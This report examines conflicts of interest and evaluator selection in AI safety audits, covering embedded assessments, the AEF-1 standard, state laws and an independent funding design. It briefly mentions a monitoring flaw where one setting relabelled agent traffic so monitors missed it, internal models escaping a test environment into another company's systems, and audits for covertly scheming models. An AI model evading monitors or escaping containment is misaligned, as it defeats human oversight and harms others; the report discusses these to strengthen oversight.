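# Conflicts of interest and self-reported expertise in assigning evaluators to AI safety audits

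## How evaluators are chosen for AI safety audits and what they declare

An AI safety audit is a structured outside check of an AI company's safety claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. This report calls the company the developer and the person or organisation that examines it the evaluator, though the parties may use "auditor", "assessor" or "reviewer". An evaluator may test whether a model could help a user make a biological weapon, or whether the developer would notice if its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, began to evade its controls. These tests require different skills, and the people who assign the work often know less about those skills than the candidates do. They therefore rely on self-reports, which are statements an evaluator makes about its own expertise, interests or preferences that the assigner has not checked.

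Evaluators can use a false self-report to win a contract, get assigned to a particular company or hide a stake in the result. Scientific conferences face a similar problem when they match papers to reviewers, and much of the formal theory comes from research on that setting. Applying it to AI audits requires some care.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes several kinds of work that evaluators do for developers. In confirmation, the evaluator reviews or repeats the developer's own tests. For example, it might re-run the tests of a model that fell narrowly short of a danger threshold. In a robustness assessment, the evaluator uses its own methods, which can include attacks on the model's safeguards. Evaluators also supply expertise that the developer lacks, such as in biosecurity, and help to design its internal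 tests. This work is closer to consulting than to auditing, because the evaluator is not judging anyone's claim. One organisation can do both, so it may end up judging a system that it helped to improve.

### Who selects and pays the evaluators

As of late 2026, AI developers usually choose their own evaluators, by invitation or by contract. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invites external experts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the industry, outside audits happen when a developer opts in or when it commissions and pays for them.

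Until recently, most evaluators tested models remotely through a programming interface. In 2026, a few began to work inside developers' offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement an embedded assessment and dates the first one to March 2026. For that assessment, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let one staff member of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley) spend three weeks attacking part of the system it uses to monitor its internal agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitors missed it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The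 engagement was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned.

The second embedded assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's internal models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI in July and August to investigate how the models had behaved. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators initially had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The return visits let them clear up questions and fix weaknesses in earlier drafts of their report, but required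 OpenAI's agreement.

In September, in response to public alarm over the incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an embedded team with ongoing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document under which each company should partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The National Law Review observed that the accord does not define who counts as independent or what qualifications an auditor needs, and gives the government no part in selecting or approving one, so each company chooses its own partner.

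Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is commercial and differs from METR's. Kalkar and colleagues describe it as the start of a full-service evaluation practice and cite it as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for.

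A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their roles. Apollo looks for models that secretly work against their developer's intentions, and for gaps in the safeguards that should catch them. METR examines alignment (whether a model does what it should) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses models during training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which puts it near the consulting end of the range.

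Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one of these projects, a six-week pilot due to start in early December, in unusual detail. OpenAI must review and approve each staff member Transluce embeds, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce may request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and the agreement bars publication of results on models that exist only inside the company. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access, and has promised to report which requests OpenAI turned down.

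Apollo has a larger presence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under scoped rules of access. Critics objected to the narrow scope. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the partners credible and the investigations valuable but insisted that the programme falls short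 of Altman's pledge. Even when evaluators are good, it still matters that the developer picked them.

Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies choose and pay for their own evaluations. Companies did the choosing in every engagement described above, but they paid for only some of them. METR is funded by donations and takes no compensation for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Developers do give it access and tokens (units of model use), and it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for audits. Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

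A developer's main leverage over such an evaluator is the ability to withhold access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker who has worked on auditing bills, recounted what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The remark is second-hand and its speakers are anonymous, but the incentive it describes exists even when evaluators take no fees. Charnock and colleagues raise a related worry, that a developer free to commission audits case by case may do so mostly when it expects favorable results.

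But an invitation does not guarantee a lenient report. Separately from the embedded programme, Anthropic also invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and gave it about 11 weeks of internal data. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward given Amodei's public call for the industry to slow down, although an Anthropic co-founder said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Scripps News notes that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates.

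### Where self-reports enter

What evaluators must submit depends on who is choosing them. A developer that invites an evaluator typically looks at CVs, earlier reports and a proposal, and may send a questionnaire about experience and security practices. A public body that buys audits can put the work out to tender, in which case bidders describe their staff and methods in the terms they expect to score well. Registries have their own forms. A California law will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Another lets organisations seek designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs) by demonstrating expertise and independence. IVOs are evaluating bodies that a government licenses or designates.

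OpenAI lists conflict disclosures among the protocols for its embedded assessments. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a small IVO could meet part of its quality requirements with written protocols and conflict declarations, whereas a large one would have a compliance team.

An assigner can easily check some of these statements, such as degrees, publications and past audits, against public records. Private shareholdings, talks about a job and friendships mostly leave no such record, and it is even harder to show that someone knows more than they admit. Claims of expertise in auditing itself are also difficult to judge at present because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist yet. Some kinds of audit are also new, such as audits of the monitoring of internal agents, which METR first piloted in March 2026.

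It also matters who reads the declaration. Under the Transluce agreement, OpenAI, the developer, screens for conflicts. It has good reason to worry about an evaluator with ties to a rival company, but less reason to worry about one who hopes to work for OpenAI, the tie the public would most want to know about.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional, personal or ideological tie that could bias an evaluator's judgement of a developer. An evaluator with a conflict may still judge fairly, and having one is not in itself wrongdoing.

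The standard example of a financial conflict of interest is an evaluator who owns shares in the developer and loses money if a damning report lowers the share price. Anthropic states that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Such holdings may become more common as developers go public, which Anthropic was preparing to do in November 2026.

Professional conflicts arise from past, present or hoped-for work. Apollo Research's pilot builds on earlier joint projects in which it stress-tested OpenAI's training against scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims. Apollo discloses this history, and the experience is presumably part of why it is a good choice, but both sides also have reason to protect their working relationship.

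A personal conflict of interest arises from family or friendship, as when an evaluator's sister leads the team whose safeguards he is testing. Such ties are hard to avoid because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, evaluators and developers' staff often share professional and social networks.

Ideological conflicts of interest are the hardest to pin down. An evaluator who has campaigned for a halt to AI development, or one who has spent years dismissing its risks as fantasy, has a public position to defend when judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to hold such views but ask that the views not settle the finding in advance. They concede that more research is needed on how to gauge these conflicts. They also warn of a monoculture, in which evaluators and developers share one school of thought about what the risks are. Individual declarations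 would not reveal this problem, because none would look unusual.

### An example with three audits

Suppose that three developers each need one audit. Audit X concerns biological misuse, audit Y concerns cyber attacks, and audit Z concerns the monitoring of internal AI agents. Evaluators A, B and C can take one audit each. A match score, a number from 0 to 1, expresses how well an evaluator suits an audit (papers on peer review call it similarity). The true scores are:

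| Evaluator | X: biological misuse | Y: cyber | Z: agent monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

An assignment rule turns reports, scores and declared conflicts into a list of who audits what. Here the rule picks whichever of the six possible lists has the highest total score. With honest reports, that list assigns A to X, B to Y and C to Z, for a total of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3. The second-best list swaps B and C and totals 2.1. C's strongest subject is cyber, but B is better at it, so the total is higher when C audits Z.

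C secretly holds shares in the developer audited in X. If the scores were honest, C would not be assigned to X anyway. But C would profit from a favorable verdict there, and it could get itself assigned to X by reporting a well-chosen set of false scores.

### Four ways to misreport

Evaluators overstate their expertise to win work and the fees, access or reputation that come with it. If the developer in Y hires on its own and picks whoever claims the highest score in cyber, C beats B by claiming 0.9 instead of 0.7, and the developer gets the weaker evaluator.

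An evaluator may understate its expertise to avoid an audit that is dull, badly paid or likely to end in a lawsuit, or to stay free for something better. If B does not want Y, it can claim a score of 0.5 there instead of 0.8, which will look like mere modesty. The honest list now appears to be worth 2.0 and the runner-up still appears to be worth 2.1, so the rule moves B to Z and C to Y. This reduces the true total match quality by 0.2.

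An evaluator hides a conflict because declaring it could mean losing the assignment, having to sell shares, or embarrassing the people involved. Some will also want to influence the audit's result.

An evaluator may have reason to invent a conflict, because a declared conflict normally removes it from the audit outright, whereas a low score is only one number that the rule weighs against others. Few assigners demand proof from someone who offers to step aside. B could avoid Y by claiming a tie to that developer. It could also use false declarations to steer itself into a particular audit. If B claims conflicts in both Y and Z, and every evaluator must have an audit, the rule has to assign B to X. That moves A, by far the best biologist of the three, to an audit it is poorly suited to, and the highest possible total falls from 2.3 to 1.6.

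These motives follow from how assignment works. They do not show that METR, Apollo or anyone else has acted on them.

### Lies and honest mistakes

Evaluators can misreport their expertise in good faith. A specialist in network security may sincerely believe that her skills carry over to watching hundreds of AI agents at once, and find out on site that they do not. A similar limit appeared in the investigation at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, later acknowledged a lack of good approaches for understanding what many agents are doing together. He also wrote that the AI tools used in the analysis often left out key details or were overconfident. This was a limit of the methods, and no CV or questionnaire beforehand would have revealed how much it would matter.

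People can also fail to declare a conflict unintentionally. They forget what their investment funds hold, and someone with a settled view of AI risk may regard it as correct and see nothing to declare. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias.

Penalties for false statements may deter evaluators from lying about their expertise, but they do little about an evaluator who sincerely rates its expertise at 0.9 when it is really 0.5. A rule that removes every advantage from lying has the same limit, because it leads evaluators to report what they believe about themselves, which may be wrong. A proficiency test, in which the evaluator works on cases whose right answer the tester already knows, can detect both lies and sincere mistakes.

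There are three main responses to deliberate misreporting. First, evaluators can declare their conflicts of interest, which the parties can then manage through disclosure, limits on the evaluator's role, or recusal (withdrawal from the audit). Second, someone other than the developer can choose the evaluator, so that evaluators no longer get their next assignment by pleasing the company they audit. Third, the designers of the assignment rule can make it strategyproof, which means that no evaluator can do better by reporting falsely, whatever the others report.

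## The case for declaring conflicts and managing them

Much of the expertise an AI safety audit needs belongs to people who have worked for or with developers. Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. A rule that excluded everyone with a tie to a developer would therefore exclude many of the people most likely to find a fault. Declaring conflicts and managing them case by case keeps those people available.

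### What a blanket ban would cost

According to METR, the flaw it found in Anthropic's monitoring was hard to spot without inside knowledge. A former member of the monitoring team would have had that knowledge from the start, but she might also have had shares in the company, old friends on the team and some pride in the design she was attacking. Even if she wanted to sell her shares, she might not be able to, because shares in a private company are often hard to sell.

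The three-audit example gives a rough idea of how much match quality can fall when conflicts bar evaluators. Suppose evaluator A, the best biologist of the three, once worked for the developer in audit X. If that tie bars A from X, B moves to X and total match quality drops to 1.6, as it did when B invented two conflicts. A narrower rule would let A design tests and explain results for X, while someone without the tie writes the conclusions.

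Medical societies already use a rule of this kind. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. On their treatment guideline panels, a member with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An AI audit rarely ends in a vote, but someone still decides what the evidence supports, and a graded rule would keep the conflicted specialist out of that decision. The same reasoning supports a stricter rule on owning shares for the person who leads an audit than for a colleague who runs a single test and declares her shares.

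The rule transfers imperfectly to technical audits, though, because much of the judgement goes into choosing which attacks to try. A specialist who doesn't vote on the result can still influence it by quietly leaving out the most promising attack.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors must be free of commercial and political influence. They call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard contract terms, so that a developer cannot shop around for a favorable auditor. Beyond disclosure, they propose cooling-off periods, which require people to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. For someone leaving a developer, the wait reduces the chance that she audits her own recent work. For someone leaving an auditor, it weakens the incentive to write a lenient report in the hope of being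 hired by the developer. Where one organisation lacks the skills for an audit, they suggest using subcontractors or consortia.

Developers have their own reason to accept cooling-off periods, which Charnock and colleagues list among the ways to protect a company's intellectual property when evaluators work on site. But a clause that protects a developer's secrets is different from one that protects the audit. After an audit of Anthropic, the company would want to keep the evaluator from joining OpenAI, whereas protecting the audit requires keeping her from joining Anthropic.

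Professional rules can prevent some conflicts before anyone has to declare them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to developers they evaluate. Some evaluators now do both auditing and consulting for the same clients. Kalkar and colleagues would also make an IVO's designation depend on its staff holding current certificates, and they want training programmes to teach a code of ethics like those in medicine, law and banking.

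### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Evaluators have already written detailed rules for themselves. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, by Conrad Stosz and colleagues. On its *Governance* page, Transluce calls AEF-1 a standard and checklist and says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Stosz is Transluce's head of governance. The people who drafted the rules therefore know the work well, but they are also subject to those rules.

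Kalkar and colleagues and Bak-Coleman between them describe the main provisions on conflicts:

| Tie | Treatment under AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| Direct equity in the evaluated company, held by the individual evaluator or immediate family | Recusal |
| Organisational or financial control of the evaluator by the developer | Incompatible with the standard |
| A competitor's equity stake in the evaluating organisation | Disclosure |
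| Evaluation staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor | A specific question on the checklist |
| Other potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | A general duty of clear disclosure |

The AI Evaluator Forum added conditions for on-site work in September 2026, after developers began promising to host embedded evaluators. Its public letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, would bar a frontier company (one that builds the most advanced models) from owning or governing its embedded evaluators. The evaluators should also have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

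Kalkar and colleagues would rule out both a bonus for a clean report and a bounty for each fault. The bonus would clearly breach the last condition, and the bounty would encourage the evaluator to exaggerate small problems.

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. The checklist question on employment covers only jobs that staff hold during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the developer last month, finished a consulting contract with it last week or has a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission as relevant.

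He gives three examples. In METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was no. A second researcher had consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists that researcher as a contributor to the safety document for GPT-4o. The same researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. A third researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his earlier job.

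None of these examples shows a biased result. METR's study reached a conclusion awkward for Anthropic, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure section. So an evaluator can disclose a tie even when no specific checklist question covers it.

Specific questions matter more for an evaluator who would rather keep quiet. If the form covers only "relevant" conflicts, he can tell himself that an informal chat about a job does not count, but he would have to lie to hide the chat if asked whether he had discussed a job with the developer in the past year.

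The family rule has a similar gap. As Bak-Coleman describes it, the rule covers spouses, their equivalents and dependents. He imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. He says no specific item on the checklist would catch this.

He also notes that AEF-1 does not expressly bar control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work because of it. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The investment was public when OpenAI chose the firm, so OpenAI presumably knew of and accepted it. Readers of a Goodfire report would still want to know that OpenAI's rival had a stake in the firm.

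Bak-Coleman also objects that donors to evaluating organisations can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. More questions on the form could fix this. He further argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. This objection is harder to meet, because every evaluator that depends on invitations has the same hope, and readers would learn nothing about any one of them from a declaration. Someone other than the developer would have to invite the evaluators to remove this problem.

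### What published reports disclose

A declaration helps outsiders only if they can read it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of background facts to publish with every evaluation, on a separate card or inside the report.

Two parts of the card bear on conflicts of interest. Under auditor identity, evaluators describe their expertise, track record and perspective. Under process integrity, they explain how they were chosen, who funded them and what incentives the payment created.

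Evaluators could protect their privacy by anonymising their background information and combining it for the whole team. But if a team of ten reports only that two members used to work for the developer, readers won't know whether either of them led the audit.

Staufer and colleagues also checked how much evaluators and developers were already reporting. They scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, on each part of the card, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. Process integrity had the lowest average, at 0.15. Three reports scored 1 on it, all of them developers' own papers, one from Cohere and two from Google. The other 17 scored 0, including every report in the sample from Apollo, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Twelve of the 20 reports described the auditors'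 expertise, but only three described their background.

These scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how well or independently anyone did the work. They also predate AEF-1, and the checklists that METR now publishes suggest that practice has improved since. Researchers had neglected the subject too. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 25 earlier papers on evaluation and auditing, and 14 did not mention the reporting of process integrity.

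### What the law requires

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), external evaluators work without a uniform set of rules. Lawmakers have begun to write some. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American laws and bills, and on the Illinois and EU provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote.

| Rule | Status | Main requirement | Who decides that an evaluator qualifies |
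|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | Government Operations Agency |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Organisations that want IVO status demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods | Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers retain a competent, financially independent third party for a yearly audit from 2028 | No authority specified |
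| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, Appendix 3.5 | Applies to companies that sign it | Signatories ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators test their models | The signatory has to ensure it |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers undergo an IVO assessment every six months | Department of Commerce, by licence |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Organisations that want an IVO licence show independence from the AI industry and rigorous methods | Ohio Attorney General |

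Illinois and the EU place the duty on the developer. In Illinois, the developer must retain an auditor each year, so it also chooses the auditor. An evaluator would then normally declare its conflicts to the company it is about to audit. If that company is content with a friendly auditor, it has little reason to examine the declaration closely.

The Illinois requirement of financial independence presumably allows an ordinary audit fee, since the developer has to hire someone. It most clearly applies to shareholdings and other large financial ties, and it does not cover friendships or beliefs because they are not financial. The EU wording is broader, but officials are still working out what it should mean. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence that these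 evaluators need.

California's approach puts a public agency between the evaluator and the developer. But SB 813 does not require developers to use an IVO, so a developer that dislikes the designated organisations can hire a different evaluator or none at all.

Connecticut has tried to give companies a reason to take part. A law passed in May 2026 set up a pilot with up to five state-approved IVOs, and companies whose systems they verify can obtain what the law calls "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

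California lawmaker Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can pose a conflict of interest. Registering the evaluators does not change who signs those contracts. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed an expert group to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and set standards for an adequate audit. The group was due to report in November 2026.

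The FRONTIER AI Act would combine mandatory assessment with public licensing, so a developer could not simply avoid licensed evaluators. The Ohio bill has the clearest penalty for a false declaration, since the state could revoke an IVO's licence if its independence is compromised. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, could weaken deterrence because it would shield IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That exception might cover a knowingly false declaration, but probably not a careless one.

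### Policing a declaration

In the example, evaluator C secretly holds shares in the developer that audit X concerns. Suppose an independent body, rather than the developer, collects declarations before assigning any work. C would then have to list its shares, past and prospective jobs, consulting contracts, investors and close relatives' holdings, going back over a fixed period.

If C declares its shares in X, the body bars it from auditing X but lets it audit Y or Z. The best list does not change, because C was not assigned to X on it. C loses the chance to influence the audit of a company it partly owns, but keeps the work it is suited to. A blanket ban would take away all of C's work and give it far more reason to lie.

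The body then compares the declaration with other records. Bak-Coleman drew his examples from personal websites, lists of contributors and funding announcements, which suggests that public records can reveal a good deal. To check private shareholdings, the body would need documents from the evaluator, such as account statements. It should also ask for evidence when an evaluator wants to step aside, because otherwise B could still do so by inventing a tie.

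A determined liar may still go undetected. If C keeps its shares in a friend's name and doesn't declare them, public records are unlikely to reveal them. This is a serious weakness, but some hidden interests come to light later. For example, an evaluator who was secretly negotiating for a job may take it, and a cooling-off period makes taking it a breach even if nobody can prove when the talks began.

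A signed false answer is also easier to punish than silence. An inspector who discovers the shares only has to show that C owned them and denied it, which is much simpler than showing that the shares changed the verdict. None of this deters an evaluator who is confident they won't be caught.

Once an evaluator has declared a tie, someone has to choose between recusal and a lesser safeguard. AEF-1 requires recusal for direct equity. A consulting contract that ended three years ago might only require publishing the tie or having a second evaluator check the relevant findings. Neither the evaluator nor the developer should decide, since both may want the audit to go ahead. In Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, however, the developer does the screening.

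Declarations also go out of date. Apollo's staff are due to work inside OpenAI for four months, which is long enough to receive a job offer or form a friendship. An evaluator should therefore report changes as they happen and reconfirm its declaration before publishing its findings.

Kalkar and colleagues take the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, as their model for inspection. They propose a body that designates IVOs and periodically reviews their conflict controls, qualifications and reporting. It would also examine a mix of randomly selected audits, high-stakes audits and audits that had drawn credible complaints. Random selection helps expose hidden conflicts because an evaluator cannot avoid scrutiny just by keeping its work uncontroversial. Complaints help because a colleague or former partner may know about a tie that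 no database records. The body would not carry out audits itself, because doing so would give it a conflict of interest.

Its sanctions would rise with the seriousness of the problem. An IVO would get a deadline to correct minor faults, and would have to pay for new analysis or testing if its evidence did not support its conclusions. After serious or repeated faults, it would get no new assignments and would face a review of its designation, which the body could revoke. Brundage and colleagues similarly want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from the government.

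Losing accreditation would be a heavy penalty for a firm that depends on audits for its income. An individual might move to another organisation, so records and sanctions would have to follow people as well as firms. Until accreditation bodies exist, evaluators mostly report on their own compliance with AEF-1.

### Shared circles and shared beliefs

Friendships and beliefs are harder to declare on a form. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. Evaluators can declare a spouse or a close friend, but they could not reasonably list everyone they have met at conferences and parties over ten years, and if they did, nobody would know which names mattered.

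An earlier post, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces some of these connections among the Forum's members. A METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, another organisation in this circle, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on extreme risks from AI.

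These links somewhat support the worry about a monoculture, since METR and Transluce are two of the four organisations that OpenAI chose for its embedded assessments. They do not show that anyone has softened a finding.

Critics of these evaluators also have beliefs about AI risk. Bak-Coleman dismisses the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity as "crank claims". If he audited a safeguard against loss of control over AI systems, that view would be as relevant as the view of an evaluator who was alarmed about the risk. Recusing everyone with a firm opinion on AI risk would leave mostly people who had not thought much about it.

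Kalkar and colleagues accept that disclosure and recusal suit financial conflicts better than ideological ones. For ideological conflicts, they propose instead to limit how far an evaluator's beliefs can influence the work. Before testing begins, the evaluator would record the question, the methods and the evidence it would need to reach a conclusion. It would document and justify any later change, and its report would separate planned tests from later additions. A reader could then notice if an evaluator who expected to find danger had kept adding tests until one failed, or if a sceptic had stopped early. The evaluator would also record the evidence and analytical decisions behind each finding, so that someone with different views could challenge it.

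Even a careful evaluation plan can omit a risk that the evaluator dismisses. An evaluator that believes AI agents will never resist control, for example, may not test for resistance at all. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have lawmakers, rather than IVOs, decide which risks call for regulation.

In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and let them explain where their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff. This addresses shared beliefs better than a longer disclosure form does, because a second team can notice an assumption that the first did not know it was making. It works only if the teams think differently, and developers currently choose the teams.

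## The case for taking the choice of evaluator away from the audited company

An evaluator can declare every shareholding, job offer and friendship and still hope that the developer will hire it again. This conflict of interest remains as long as the developer awards the contracts.

### The incentive that disclosure leaves in place

Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from auditing one developer, and expects a 90% chance of renewal after a reassuring report but a 50% chance after a damning one. A damning report would then cost it $400,000 in expected fees for the next year alone. Publishing the contract, the fee and a truthful statement that it holds no shares would not change either chance. If a third party awarded the contracts without regard to the verdict, the chances would be equal, and the evaluator would lose no fees by reporting what it found.

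Letting developers choose their evaluators can bias audits even if no evaluator changes its judgment to please a developer. Two evaluators with no conflict of interest to declare may honestly disagree about how much evidence is needed to call a safeguard adequate. A developer that is free to choose will tend to hire the one that is easier to satisfy, which then grows while its stricter rival runs short of work.

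Kalkar and colleagues argue that when companies can shop around for evaluators, evaluators write favorable reports to win repeat business, as credit-rating agencies did for the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that many evaluators are small, so they risk depending on a single client. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its books and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

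Some evaluators refuse fees. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the auditing institute AVERI took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, although it accepts usage credits from six companies, including DeepMind. But an unpaid evaluator still needs an invitation, and someone has to fund its work. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic money too unpredictable and scarce to support the field as it grows. AVERI's Miles Brundage has raised the idea of pooling industry funding to pay for audits at scale.

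### How a compulsory fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues have published a detailed design for such a pool. Developers would pay for audits but would not choose their evaluators or influence the findings. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could win work under the scheme.

The process starts with a law requiring developers to pay in advance. Fees would rise with the expected workload, which depends partly on how complex the assessment is and how often the model changes. The argument for charging developers is that they profit from the risk and know more about it than anyone else. Drug companies have paid fees towards reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, and American public companies must help fund the board that oversees their auditors. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta put $130 million into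 an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content moderation, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

A fund administrator would hold the money. It would operate under the body that designates IVOs but have its own governance, in which neither developers nor IVOs could take part. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and outside accountants would audit it every year. The administrator would keep a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident response. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto spending from it, so a doubtful finding could be retested even if both objected.

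An allocation committee would then oversee who gets each audit. Its members would serve fixed terms, disclose their conflicts and recuse themselves under published rules. Developers and bidders could give technical advice on the request for proposals but could not vote on awards. Even this advisory role carries some risk, because a developer that helps describe the job can tailor the description to a bidder it favors.

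Evaluators would bid by submitting the pre-evaluation plan that Kalkar and colleagues also use to limit the influence of beliefs. In the three-audit example, a bid for audit Z would specify the version of the monitoring system, the attacks to try, the records needed and the evidence that would support a conclusion. The committee would first check each bid's technical adequacy, security, expertise and staffing, then compare prices only among the bids that passed. It would also consider how an IVO's earlier audits had fared in the designating body's quality reviews.

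When several bidders qualify, the committee would either rotate the work among them or hold a transparent competition that does not favor incumbents. Rotation weakens the incentive to please a developer because, whatever the evaluator writes, it cannot expect to return the next year. The next evaluator may also find what the last one missed. However, each new team has to learn the developer's systems, and METR's work at Anthropic showed how much such knowledge can matter.

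The developer could object to the committee's choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications. This would stop it from rejecting evaluators until it got a friendly one. But a developer has little reason to object to an evaluator who has friendly ties to it, so the committee would have to find those ties itself.

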